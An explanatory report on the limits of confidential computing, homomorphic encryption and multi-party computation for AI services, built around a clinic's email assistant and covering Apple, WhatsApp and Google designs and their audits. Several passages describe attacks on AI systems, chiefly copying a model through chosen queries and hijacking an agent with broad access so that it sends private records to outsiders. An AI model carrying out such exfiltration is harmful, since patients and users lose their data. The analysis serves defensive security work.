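# Limits of encryption as a defence for AI systems: what protecting data in use does not protect against

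## What it means to protect data in use

Encryption turns readable data (plaintext) into ciphertext, which is useless to anyone without the right key. Engineers have long used it to protect data at rest, on a disk or in a backup, and data in transit between the two ends of a connection. Data in transit is usually encrypted with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the "https" in a web address. The third state is data in use, which is data that a program is computing on. Ordinary encryption does not protect data in this state, because a processor cannot usefully multiply two numbers that it holds only as ordinary ciphertext. The program first has to decrypt them into memory.

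Whoever controls the machine can read that memory. On rented machines this is the operator, meaning the company that runs them, its staff, and anyone who has broken into its systems. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, states that even if a customer encrypts its disks and network traffic, the cloud provider still has unrestricted access to the memory of the customer's virtual machines.

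Three techniques try to close this gap by letting a machine compute a useful answer from data its operator cannot read. The first, confidential computing, relies on hardware that isolates part of a processor. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, uses the term only for hardware-based methods in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). The other two, fully homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation, rely on mathematics.

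Language models make the problem harder because two owners have secrets to protect. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes the model owner, the data owner and the provider of the machines. The model owner wants to protect the weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves), and the data owner wants to keep its questions and the model's answers secret. The computation, however, needs full access to all of these at once.

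A hypothetical clinic uses a language-model assistant to handle patients' emails about prescriptions, test results and appointments. The assistant reads the emails, looks things up in the patients' records and sends messages to patients, pharmacies and other doctors. The clinic has no machine that can run the model, so the assistant runs in a cloud provider's data centre, on weights that belong to a model company. The clinic does not want either company to read patients' emails, and the model company does not want the cloud provider to copy its weights.

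### Confidentiality, integrity, availability

Security engineers group possible failures under three goals. Confidentiality means that only the right parties can read the data, integrity means that nobody has wrongly changed it, and availability means that the system works when someone needs it. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (Ross and Swanson, 2004) gave US federal agencies a way to classify their systems by the agency's concern for each goal and the harm that a failure would do. At the clinic, confidentiality fails when a stranger learns that a patient takes HIV medication. Integrity fails when a dose of 5 mg becomes 50 mg somewhere between the record and the reply. Availability fails when the assistant is down on Monday morning with forty emails waiting.

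Confidentiality, integrity and availability can fail separately, and a technique can protect one without protecting another. The Confidential Computing Consortium asks for three properties in protected hardware: outsiders cannot view the data inside it, cannot alter that data, and cannot alter the code that runs there. The first property is confidentiality, and the other two are forms of integrity. The Consortium deliberately leaves out availability. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) puts denial of service by the host out of scope, since a hostile host can always cut the network or the power.

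Integrity here also means only that the data has not changed inside the boundary, which is less than a clinic manager might assume. If a patient's email contained false or malicious content when it arrived, the hardware preserves that content unchanged.

### One request, step by step

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor with memory that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read. The most important form for large models protects a whole virtual machine, which is a computer made of software that shares a physical machine with others. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine, and the host that runs it cannot read its memory. Intel sells the processor features for this as TDX, and AMD sells them as SEV-SNP. Large language models also need graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate devices, so the protection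 must cover them too. Red Hat (2026) lists NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations as supporting this, with Rubin to follow.

The sequence in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* starts before any patient writes. The model company builds and signs the image the virtual machine will start from, encrypts the weights, and writes a policy on when its key server may release the key to them. The cloud provider then launches the machine. At this point the provider has the weights only as ciphertext.

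Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the code running in a TEE. A verifier program sends the virtual machine a nonce, a random number used only once. Software in the virtual machine collects evidence from the processor and the GPU, adds measurements of the software that started up, and binds everything to the nonce so that nobody can reuse an old report. Each measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the software changes. The verifier compares the hashes with expected values and rejects any that don't match. It also rejects revoked certificates and disabled security features.

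*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a verifier can trace the signature on a GPU's report to NVIDIA. NVIDIA fuses a unique identity key into each chip during manufacture, and a chain of five certificates links the key that signs the report to NVIDIA's root certificate. The researchers instrumented the one open-source component of NVIDIA's system and pieced together the rest from patents and talks. The report holds 64 measurement records, which the verifier compares with approved values that NVIDIA publishes. Intel advises that checking the GPU alone is weaker than checking both devices, because the GPU depends on the processor's TEE to manage the channel between them. ANSSI cautions that without software measurements, a valid signature shows only that a genuine TEE somewhere produced a report, and the code of interest could be running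 elsewhere.

Key release means giving a workload a decryption key only after its attestation passes a policy check. In the exchange that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the program in the TEE generates a new public and private key pair and puts the public key in the attestation document, which the hardware signs. The key server checks the document, uses that public key to encrypt the key that decrypts the weights, and sends the result back. The host relays this message and can copy it, but cannot decrypt it because the private key never leaves the TEE. The virtual machine can then decrypt the weights in its own memory.

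The clinic's software also fetches the attestation document, checks it, and encrypts the patient's email to the public key inside. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) calls it mutual attestation when the model's owner and the user each verify the TEE before entrusting anything to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a simpler design in which the provider's own front end decrypts the request and forwards it to the TEE. The provider can then read the email, however good the hardware is.

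The email has now reached the virtual machine, which decrypts it. According to ANSSI's paper, the processor reads ciphertext from the memory chips, decrypts it with a key specific to this workload, computes on the plaintext, and encrypts the result on the way back to the memory chips. The model therefore works on the patient's actual words. This is slightly different from encryption of data in use, which is how people often describe confidential computing and how the paper's own summary describes it.

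Those words must then travel to the GPU over a connection that is treated as untrusted. The driver in the virtual machine agrees a session key with the GPU, encrypts the data, and places it in a staging buffer that the host can see. The GPU fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it. Nertney and Mandakolathur specify AES-GCM with a 256-bit key, which attaches an authentication tag to each message. If the host changes even one bit, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails. The driver and the GPU also each keep a counter, which prevents the host from replaying old messages.

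Once the data reaches the GPU, it sits in plaintext in a protected region of memory. Gu and colleagues found that Hopper GPUs do not encrypt this memory while they work. Instead, a hardware firewall protects the data at this most sensitive point of its route by keeping the host out. The threat model excludes attacks that open the chip package to probe the memory, on the assumption that they are too impractical to guard against.

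The model writes its reply, such as a note telling the patient to stay on 5 mg. The reply returns to the virtual machine through the staging buffer as ciphertext. The virtual machine then encrypts it for the clinic, whose software decrypts it and shows it to the staff. When the virtual machine shuts down, the hardware destroys its memory keys, and a security processor on the GPU overwrites the job's remaining data before another customer can use the GPU.

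### The same request under FHE and MPC

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a server compute on ciphertext and return an encrypted result without ever decrypting. *Confidential computing* (2025), a briefing from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes the steps. Following them, the clinic would make a key and keep it, encrypt the email, and send the ciphertext to the cloud provider. The provider would run the model's arithmetic on the ciphertext and return an encrypted reply, without being able to read either the email or the reply. The clinic would then decrypt the reply. The email would not need attestation or key release to protect it, because it would never exist as plaintext on the server.

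Arithmetic on encrypted numbers can give a meaningful answer because the ciphertexts of homomorphic encryption schemes keep a hidden structure. One operation on two ciphertexts yields a ciphertext of the sum of the two plaintexts, and another yields a ciphertext of their product. A neural network consists mostly of additions and multiplications, and polynomials can approximate the remaining steps, so a long enough chain of these operations can in principle run the whole model.

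FHE hides the email from the server but usually not the model, because the server needs the unencrypted weights to determine which calculations to do. The clinic also can't tell whether the server ran the right model. In the Confidential Computing Consortium's comparison, homomorphic encryption provides neither code integrity nor attestation, and by itself cannot ensure that the server did the correct operations. The Swiss centre expects FHE to be the long-term solution but judges current methods too inefficient for general data processing, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not consider it mature enough for AI models at scale.

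Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a family of protocols that let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The clinic would split its email into two pieces, each meaningless alone, and send them to two companies it trusts not to collude.

Suppose the secret is the number 5 and the function is f(x) = 3x + 2. All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The clinic picks a random number, 40, and sends it to company A. It sends 66 to company B, because 40 + 66 = 106, which leaves the remainder 5. Each number alone is random, so neither company can learn anything about the 5 from the number it receives. Company A computes 3 × 40 + 2 = 122, which leaves 21. Company B computes 3 × 66 = 198, which leaves 97, without adding the 2 because only one company should add it. The clinic adds the two results, 21 and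 97, to get 118, which leaves 17, the same as 3 × 5 + 2.

This example used splitting in place of encryption and adding in place of decryption, with no attestation or key release. The model company can split its weights too, so MPC can hide both the model and the email. The companies then have to multiply hidden numbers together, which takes extra material or extra messages between them, and a language model does an enormous number of these multiplications. The weak point of MPC is its assumption that A and B won't collude, because they can recover the email by pooling their pieces. Basic protocols also assume that both companies compute honestly, while stronger ones add checks that detect cheating.

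| Technique | Who is kept out | Where plaintext exists | Who holds the key | Whether the result is checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS | Anyone on the network between the two ends | At both ends, including the server's ordinary memory | Both ends share a session key | Detects changes on the way; no check on what the server computed |
| TEE | The operator, its host software and other customers | On the user's device, inside the confidential virtual machine and in the GPU's protected memory | The hardware holds the memory keys; a key server holds the key to the weights until attestation passes | Attestation identifies the code; nothing checks the answer itself |
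| FHE | The server and its operator, as far as the user's data goes | On the user's device; the server usually holds the weights in the open | The user | Not by itself |
| MPC | Each computing party, as long as too few of them collude | With the owners of the inputs and whoever receives the result | No single party; each holds one piece of the data | Only in protocols built against cheating parties |

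The TEE entry in the last column needs explanation because the Consortium argues that, since a TEE protects code, users can also trust the results. That is fair if trust means that the named program produced the answer. But a language model running exactly as built, on working hardware, can still give a wrong answer, such as an incorrect dose.

### The correctness identity

None of these techniques would be of any use if it changed the answer. Cryptographers state the requirement for FHE as an identity:

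Dec(Eval(f, Enc(x))) = f(x)

Here x is the input and f is the function that the server computes, which in the clinic's case is the model. Enc encrypts the input, Eval carries out f on the ciphertext, and Dec decrypts the result. The identity requires the decrypted result to equal f(x) computed directly on the unencrypted input. Some schemes satisfy it only up to a small rounding error or a tiny chance of failure, but neither affects the argument below.

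The identity also holds for the other techniques if Enc, Eval and Dec are read slightly more loosely. For a TEE, Enc is encryption to the attested key, Eval is everything that happens between the ciphertext arriving and the encrypted reply leaving, and Dec is the decryption of that reply on the clinic's device. For MPC, Enc is splitting the input into shares and Dec is adding up the output shares. In each case the left side is the protected service and the right side is the unprotected function, and the two are equivalent to someone who only sends inputs and reads outputs.

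It follows that any attack which works by choosing x or reading f(x) works unchanged under encryption. Suppose an attacker sends inputs to the bare function, perhaps choosing each one based on earlier answers, until the attack succeeds. If the protected service replaces the function, the first answer is the same by the identity. The attacker therefore chooses the same second input and gets the same second answer, and this continues until the attack succeeds. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, but if the random draws are treated as a further input to f, the attack succeeds exactly as often as before.

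Suppose a model is the function f(x) = 3x + 2. Its owner keeps the 3 and the 2 secret, and an attacker knows only that the function has the form ax + b. The attacker sends 0 and gets 2, so b is 2. The attacker then sends 1 and gets 5, so a is 3. Two queries have copied the entire model. Under FHE, the attacker encrypts the 0, the server returns a ciphertext that it cannot read, and the attacker decrypts it to get the same 2. The encryption hides the queries from the server but does not stop the attacker from copying the model. A real language model has billions of parameters, and experiments are needed to determine how much of one an attacker can copy through queries, but any difficulty would not come from the encryption.

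An attacker can control the output just as well by choosing x. Anyone who knows the function and wants the output 17 solves 3x + 2 = 17 and sends 5. ANSSI warns that confidential computing does nothing for a vulnerable application, and gives the example of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for a name or a search term. The hostile text is a valid input, just as 5 is a valid x. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* also lists vulnerable code inside the confidential virtual machine among the things its design does not protect against.

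The argument applies only to attacks that need nothing more than x and f(x). If the technique holds, an operator who used to read patient mail straight out of memory can no longer do so, and this is a real gain. The identity also does not cover what a service reveals besides its answers, such as how long it takes to reply or how large its messages are. Engineers call these leaks side channels, and a scheme can have them even if it satisfies the identity perfectly.

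Anyone with an email account can choose part of the input x by writing to the clinic. The clinic's software correctly encrypts the email to the attested key, and it reaches the model unaltered and unseen by the operator. Since the assistant can send messages, part of the output f(x) may also go to a pharmacy, a patient, or whoever wrote the email.

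## The case for keeping the operator out

Companies that run AI services usually promise not to misuse what their customers send. Builders of confidential AI services object that outsiders cannot check this promise and that a company can break it by accident. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the company's cloud service of that name, gives several examples. A new version of a program may start logging user data without anyone noticing. An engineer investigating a fault may record traffic at the load balancer, which spreads incoming requests over many servers, and save thousands of readable requests. An administrator may back up a live server during an outage and copy user data along with everything else. Ransomware gangs try to steal administrators' passwords to get the same access.

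The builders' answer is to remove the company's ability to read requests. If nobody there can read a request, it matters much less whether an employee is curious, careless or bribed, or whether an intruder has an employee's password. The same reasoning extends to court orders for records, although Apple's post mentions only staff and attackers. A company that kept no records and could not read the requests as they passed has nothing to hand over. A court order to change the software so that it starts keeping requests is harder to guard against. The technical limit helps there only if the company cannot make the change secretly, and the services below differ a good deal on this.

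### Apple's five requirements

Apple uses end-to-end encryption for its messaging service, but a model cannot summarise an email it cannot read. Apple therefore set five requirements for servers that read users' emails.

Stateless computation means that a server uses a request only to answer it and deletes the data once it has replied, keeping nothing even for debugging. Its Secure Enclave, a separate security processor on Apple's chips, also makes new random disk encryption keys at every restart and does not save the old ones, so anything written to the disk by mistake before the restart becomes unreadable.

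A guarantee is enforceable when it rests on technical limits. Apple cannot be sure what a load balancer will do with user data during a debugging session, so it places load balancers outside the protected boundary and gives them no key.

The requirement of no privileged runtime access covers Apple's own staff, even in an emergency. The servers have no remote shell (which engineers normally use to log in and type commands), no debugging tools and no general-purpose log. Engineers get a short, fixed set of measurements instead. Trail of Bits' *PCC*, a security firm's reading of the design, points out that with so little monitoring, the service may be less reliable, and Apple's model teams may not notice when users' requests start to differ from the model's training data.

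Non-targetability assumes that a sophisticated attacker with physical access might read data out of a server. Apple photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing it and arming a tamper switch, but it also tries to make a single compromised server of little use to an attacker. Suppose there are 1,000 servers and each phone encrypts its request to 10 of them. A compromised server can then decrypt about one request in a hundred, and the attacker cannot choose whose. To read a particular person's requests reliably, the attacker would have to compromise much of the system, which somebody would probably notice.

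Verifiable transparency is the requirement most relevant to the court order to change the software. Apple publishes a measurement of every production release in a log from which nobody can remove an entry undetected, and its devices send data only to servers whose attested software appears there. Apple would therefore have to log a version that secretly kept requests before any iPhone would send data to it. This is a strong deterrent, but it has two weaknesses. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind an entry. Researchers then have to find the change in a compiled program, because Apple releases only part of the source code and nobody outside the company can rebuild the programs to compare them (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026, *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*).

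### One request through Private Cloud Compute

Suppose a doctor at the clinic asks an iPhone or a Mac to summarise a patient's email. Dittmar and colleagues, who reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices, found that the software determines whether the device's small model can handle a task. Proofreading runs on the device, while summarising runs in the cloud. The device does not show the user where a task runs, and no setting restricts it to the local model.

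The device has to show that it is entitled to use the service without revealing whose device it is. Apple does this with blind signatures, which let a service sign a number it cannot see. In a toy version, the service publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 33. To sign a number, the service raises it to the power 7. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power 3, which must give back the original number.

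The device wants a signature on the number 5. It picks a random number, 8, computes 5 × 8³ = 2,560, which leaves 19, and sends the 19. The service raises 19 to the power 7, which leaves 13, and sends that back. The device now divides by 8, meaning that it looks for the number which gives 13 when multiplied by 8. That number is 14, because 8 × 14 = 112 leaves 13. And 14 is a valid signature on 5, since 14³ = 2,744 leaves 5. The service has seen only 19 and 13. When somebody later presents 5 and 14, the service can tell that it made the signature but not for whom, because other tokens, hidden with other random numbers, would have produced the same 19. (Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits, so that nobody can work out the secret.)

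Apple issues blindly signed tokens in two stages. An identity service, which can identify the device, signs a long-lived token. The device presents that token to a second service, which cannot identify who sent it, and receives a batch of one-time tokens to use for requests.

The load balancer then proposes servers that are likely to be free, again without receiving the user's identity. The device checks their certificates and attested software, and encrypts the email to the keys of the servers that pass. It sends the ciphertext through another company's relay, using the Oblivious HTTP protocol. The relay receives the device's network address but cannot read the request, which it forwards to Apple's systems without the address. A gateway checks the one-time token. The server then decrypts the email, checks the long-lived token, writes the summary, returns it and deletes the data.

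Dittmar and colleagues tested how closely the running service follows this description. They swapped tokens between two Macs and requests still went through, although Apple's documentation says the service checks whether the two kinds of token belong together. They were able to use the same one-time token between two and five times before it stopped working. They also overwrote the signature on the long-lived token with zeros, and the server accepted it. None of this exposes an email, and a stranger would still need a valid one-time token to use the service. But Apple's published source code contains a signature check, so anyone relying on it would have wrongly believed that the server was checking signatures. The researchers also confirmed that answers do not depend on earlier requests, as should be true of a stateless service, but this does not rule out a service that quietly keeps copies.

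### Moving the service onto Google's machines

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to data centres it does not own. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and tool use, run on Google Cloud, on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors with TDX. The five requirements are unchanged. Apple's devices still accept only software Apple has approved, and Apple has added its own hardware safeguards, such as a tamper-evident ledger of the machines in use.

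Until then Apple had built, run and vouched for the machines itself, so keeping the operator out meant keeping out Apple's own staff. On Google Cloud the operator is a different company, so Apple is in much the same position as the clinic. Apple also said it would phase in the new version's full protections during a summer preview, so at first some of the requirements were only planned.

### WhatsApp and Google

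WhatsApp, which also offers end-to-end encryption, has the same difficulty when it summarises a user's unread messages on its servers. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a design close to Apple's, with anonymous credentials, a relay and attested servers, but on hardware from other companies. Google built its version to give phone features access to larger models, and *Private AI Compute* mentions summaries of voice recordings and the suggestions a Pixel phone makes to its owner.

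| Service | Hardware that handles plaintext | Who hides the user's network address | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple's chips; on Google Cloud, Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs | An outside relay company | Apple logs every production release and publishes the compiled programs |
| WhatsApp's Private Processing | AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs | Fastly | Cloudflare keeps the log; Meta releases programs to eligible researchers but keeps models and system prompts private |
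| Google's Private AI Compute | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips | Outside relay companies | Google publishes hashes of the programs; as of November 2025, outside inspection of attestation was still a plan |

Meta hired two security firms to examine its service before launch. Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks on its review and found no indication that Meta could see user data during processing or keep it afterwards (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*). The firm also found 28 problems, eight of high severity. Meta resolved six of those eight and partly resolved the other two. NCC Group reported 21 findings, of which Meta had fixed 16 by the end of the review (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025, *Security and Privacy Assessment*).

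NCC Group found a flaw that could have let Meta identify a particular user's requests. Phones encrypt each request to a public key that belongs to Meta's gateway, and at first Meta itself handed out that key. Meta could have given one user a unique key, and any request encrypted to it would have come from that user, even though the relay hid the user's network address. WhatsApp now gets the key through Fastly, which prevents this as long as Fastly and Meta do not cooperate. Trail of Bits also found that the servers running the language models did not verify the GPU's attestation. Meta now describes such a check, and the virtual machine shuts down if the GPU fails it.

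These audits partly support the builders' case, because outsiders with full access found the flaws and Meta fixed most of them before anyone used the service. They also show that much depends on details no user could check. Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that users must still trust Meta to put nothing malicious in the parts that are not open source, to guard its signing keys, and not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly. Meta's log is also weaker than Apple's on paper, because it is a simple list that Cloudflare maintains. Hess and colleagues warned that it relies on one honest central party.

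Private Processing also lets some data leave the TEE in plaintext by design. When a question needs current information, the model writes a search query and sends it to Meta, which passes it to a search engine. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, does not attach the user's identity, shows the user each query, and lets the user turn searching off. The model can still send up to 500 characters drawn from a private conversation out of the TEE for each prompt.

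Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) makes a claim as strong as the others', promising that nobody but the user, "including Google", can access the user's data. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), who reviewed the system for NCC Group over 100 person-days, judged in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that users have a high level of protection from malicious insiders, but that Google could still expose their data if it decided to do so as an organisation.

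The phone relies on Google to check the server's attestation. It encrypts its data to a public key it already has, and a Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key. Keystore decrypts the data for a front-end server only if that server presents a token from Borg Prime, the system that schedules all work on Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after verifying the server's attestation. If Google made Borg Prime issue a false token to a modified server, that server could send a copy of the data elsewhere. A single rogue administrator could not do this, because Google manages each of these systems under separate procedures.

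A court order, however, binds the whole company, not just one administrator. By NCC Group's account, Google could obey an order to copy future requests, even if it could not hand over past ones. Apple is in a similar position, since Trail of Bits noted in its reading of PCC that Apple effectively owns the keys behind its own attestation. The case that these systems resist compulsion is therefore strong for data the service has already deleted. For future data, it depends on how likely outsiders are to notice the change, and Apple's public log gives them more to check than Google's hashes do.

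Anderson and colleagues do not blame Google for falling short here, because they knew of no commercially reasonable protection that it had failed to adopt. Whoever designs the chip that sees the plaintext can always add a way to copy it. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) would remove that power in theory, but FHE and secure multi-party computation (MPC) can manage only simple tasks today, such as making a digital signature. They estimate that running a modern model takes millions to billions of times more computation than those tasks.

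### Protecting the weights

The model company has its own reasons to keep the operator out. A leaked email harms one patient, but a thief who copies the weights once has the whole model permanently. Confidential computing also lets a company run its model in places that would otherwise be too risky, without giving the host a usable copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list large cloud providers, smaller data centres close to users that reduce delays, and customers' own buildings.

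Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting model weights as a separate aim from protecting user data, and a system can do either without the other. A clinic that buys "confidential" AI might find that the protection covers only the model company's weights. If a system does both, the same program inside the trusted execution environment handles both secrets, so each side needs to know that it leaks neither. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose that all parties be able to read the program's source code and, ideally, compile it themselves and compare the result with the running program. If only the model company builds the program, the clinic cannot be sure that the company hasn't included a way to read the clinic's emails.

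The need is greatest for models with dangerous capabilities. RAND, an American research organisation, sets out five security levels for weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for systems that must withstand attackers ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation-states. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at these levels, when it is available, with three conditions: the TEE must protect against physical attacks, the key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the TEE and stay there, and the code in the TEE must be fixed in advance, audited and signed.

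Meeting the condition on the key at SL4 and SL5 would effectively require moving the key server inside the TEE, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect to be difficult to engineer. They also suggest keeping the weights from the model company's own staff from the start of training, which would make the company one of the operators to keep out. It could do this either by training inside a TEE or by destroying every unencrypted copy once the model is finished.

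### What the builders leave out

The companies that sell and use this hardware are fairly open about where its protection stops. NVIDIA lists several threats that its design does not cover, including some from inside the boundary. A model provider may supply a malicious virtual machine image that sends patients' emails to an outside address. The hardware will run that image as written, and attestation will correctly confirm that it is the one everyone agreed on. Code written without malice may still contain a vulnerability, or may write emails to a log that staff can read outside the boundary.

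NVIDIA also excludes side channels, physical attacks, and a compromised administrator of attestation or key release, who could hand keys to the wrong machine. Finally, it excludes denial of service, so it lists the provider as a party that customers must trust for availability.

Some of Apple's requirements deal with items on this list. Removing the general-purpose log addresses logging by the application, publishing every release makes a malicious image riskier to use, and inspecting and sealing servers makes physical attacks harder. A clinic that only rents a confidential virtual machine gets none of these protections and would have to arrange them itself. A model company that wants SL4 would also have to arrange its own protection against physical attacks, because RAND asks for it and NVIDIA says that its design does not provide it.

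Meta treats collusion with its hardware vendors as out of scope. It also notes that AMD excludes certain side-channel attacks from its processors' protection, so Meta has to defend against them in software.

The Confidential Computing Consortium states a more modest aim than the marketing does. In the passage that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, the goal is to reduce the access of a platform's "owner/operator/pwner" ("pwner" is slang for someone who has broken in) until this route "is not an economically or logically viable attack during execution". The phrase "during execution" excludes whatever happens to the data before and after the program runs. The word "economically" means that the protection depends on what the attacker stands to gain. A million-dollar attack would not be worthwhile against one patient's email, but it could be against the weights of a model that cost far more to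 train.

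## Three arguments against relying on it

Builders of confidential AI services want to control who can read a patient's email on a rented server. Meredith Whittaker and Udbhav Tiwari are more concerned about what an AI assistant can read on the user's own phone or laptop. Whittaker is president of the Signal Foundation, the nonprofit behind the messaging app Signal, and Tiwari is the app's vice president for strategy and global affairs. Signal encrypts messages end to end, so only the devices of the people in a conversation can decrypt them.

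### What the assistant can read and do

A secure app still has to show people their messages in plaintext. In *AI Agent, AI Spy*, a talk from December 2025, Tiwari and Whittaker argue that Signal could rely on the operating system to display messages as long as the system was neutral and did not use them for anything else. Companies are now building agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, into operating systems and browsers. One example is Microsoft's Recall. Chalmers' *Signal and the fight for private communication* describes how it takes a screenshot every few seconds, stores it on the computer and uses AI to make it searchable. A screenshot of a Signal conversation shows the decrypted messages, however well Signal encrypted them.

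Recall keeps its screenshots on the user's own machine, so there is no cloud operator to keep out, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) in a data centre would not help. Tiwari worries about the archive itself, a "honeypot" of bank details, private messages and health data that an intruder could take all at once.

Whittaker raised a second worry in a January 2026 interview in Davos, reported in The Star's *AI agents ‘perilous’ for secure apps such as Signal, Whittaker says*. An agent that books appointments or pays for things needs access to many apps. "If you give a system like that root access permissions, it can be hijacked," she said. (Root access is control over the whole device.) An attacker who hijacks the agent doesn't need to break Signal's encryption, because the agent's context window, the text it is currently working with, already contains the decrypted data.

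The clinic's assistant can likewise read every patient's record and send messages to outsiders. If an attacker gets it to send the records out, the TEE will hide the theft from the cloud provider, as it hides everything else.

Tiwari and Whittaker therefore want to limit what agents can access. They want apps like Signal to be able to mark themselves as sensitive, which would close them to agents by default, and they want users to decide app by app what an agent may read. They also want companies to disclose in plain language what their agents collect, and stronger protection for researchers who look for weaknesses. For now, Signal blanks out Recall's screenshots of it by using a Windows feature meant to stop people copying films, which Tiwari calls less than ideal.

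The cryptographer Matthew Green made a related argument in January 2025 in *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*, a post on his blog Cryptography Engineering. He points out that end-to-end encryption protects messages only until they are delivered. If one member of a group chat turns on a service that uploads everyone's messages, the encryption has still worked as designed. Green expects agents to need almost unrestricted access to people's data and more computing power than most phones have, so much of that data will go to servers.

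Green worries more about who will be allowed to question the agent. British and EU politicians have proposed laws that would require automated scanning of private messages. By Green's account, the EU proposals cover child sexual abuse images and have at times covered grooming, while the British ones extend to hate speech, terrorism and fraud. Software can match known abuse images without AI, but recognising new images or grooming takes a capable model. Green thinks these proposals had not taken effect partly because such systems are hard to build securely and companies resisted building them. A general-purpose agent would remove that obstacle. Police could ask it whether its owner seems to be cheating on taxes, without reading any documents themselves. Running the agent on the phone or in a TEE would not prevent this, because the police's question is a valid input like any other.

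Green calls Apple's Private Cloud Compute "a vastly weaker guarantee than encryption" because it depends on Apple getting many complicated features right, but he also thinks it is obviously better than servers that employees can log in to. Signal itself uses the technology. Its private contact discovery runs in Intel's SGX enclaves, an older kind of TEE, so that Signal's servers learn less about who knows whom. The security blog Unmitigated Risk (2026) praises this system.

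The builders can reply in part that a server which deletes every request after answering it cannot accumulate an archive like Recall's. They have less to say about hijacking. NVIDIA's threat model already excludes vulnerable software inside the virtual machine, so the two sides largely agree on what the hardware does but disagree about how much of the danger it removes. That depends on how easily an attacker can take over an agent.

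### Why some cryptographers distrust the chip

A TEE has to decrypt data to compute on it. Optalysys, a company that develops hardware for fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), argues that data remains vulnerable as long as a chip decrypts it anywhere. The company points to a long series of side-channel attacks, and to one in which researchers tapped the wiring between processor and memory with about $1,000 of equipment. On this view, chip makers can fix individual flaws but not the underlying design, because a TEE needs plaintext on the chip to be fast enough to be useful.

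With FHE, the user has to trust much less than with a TEE. *360 Privacy for Machine Learning*, from Zama, a company that develops FHE software, names two conditions for keeping user data safe: the encryption scheme must be secure and the key must stay on the user's device. A clinic that relies on a TEE has to trust the chip's design, the manufacturer's signing keys, the attestation service, and everyone who can get into the data centre with a probe.

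A toy version of the encryption behind most FHE schemes shows why a probe would not help. Arithmetic is again modulo 101, and the clinic's secret key is 7. To encrypt a bit, the clinic picks a random number, multiplies it by 7, adds a little random noise, and adds 50 if the bit is 1. It then sends the random number and the result as a pair. For a 1, it might pick 30 and noise of 1, which gives 210 + 1 + 50 = 261, or 59 modulo 101, so it sends (30, 59). For a 0, it might pick 12 and noise of 2, which gives 84 + 2 = 86, so it sends (12, 86).

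The server adds the pairs and gets (42, 145), which is (42, 44) modulo 101. The clinic decrypts this by subtracting 7 × 42 = 294 from 44, which gives 53 modulo 101. Since 53 is closer to 50 than to 0, the answer is 1, which is the correct sum of 1 and 0. The extra 3 is the combined noise from both ciphertexts.

Somebody who opened the server and measured every wire would find only these pairs. They could find the key in this example by trying all 101 possibilities, but a real key consists of hundreds of numbers or more. The noise is needed because ordinary algebra would otherwise recover even a key that long from enough known examples. Nobody knows an efficient method for recovering the key from noisy examples, despite years of public attempts.

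Secure multi-party computation (MPC) offers a similar advantage. An intruder who gets one company's share of the data, by bribing an employee or probing a chip, still cannot read anything from it.

Rand Hindi, Zama's chief executive, applied the argument to a new attack on TEEs that run parts of blockchains. "There is no fix for this," he said, according to Shib Magazine's *The Phantom Threat*, except to bar untrusted people from running the machines or to make them use a cloud provider. Moving to a cloud provider may well be an improvement for a blockchain whose machines belong to strangers, but the clinic would then have to trust the party it wanted to keep out.

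Zama and Optalysys both profit if customers give up on TEEs, but some people who use or support TEEs make similar complaints. Unmitigated Risk supports the technology but says that its record of vulnerabilities grows every year and that its attestation infrastructure does not work at scale. Flashbots, which works on systems that process blockchain transactions inside TEEs, states in *Zero Trust Execution Environments* that current products are not secure enough for such uses. Unlike Hindi, however, it concludes that better secure hardware is needed.

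FHE's supporters concede that it is slow, and the toy example shows one reason. Every addition increases the noise, and multiplication increases it much faster. Once the noise gets near 25, the clinic can no longer tell a 0 from a 1, so the server has to refresh the ciphertext first, which takes a lot of computation. *Open, Application-Driven FHE for Ethereum*, which favours FHE, also lists two other difficulties: managing keys and finding applications where the privacy is worth the extra computation.

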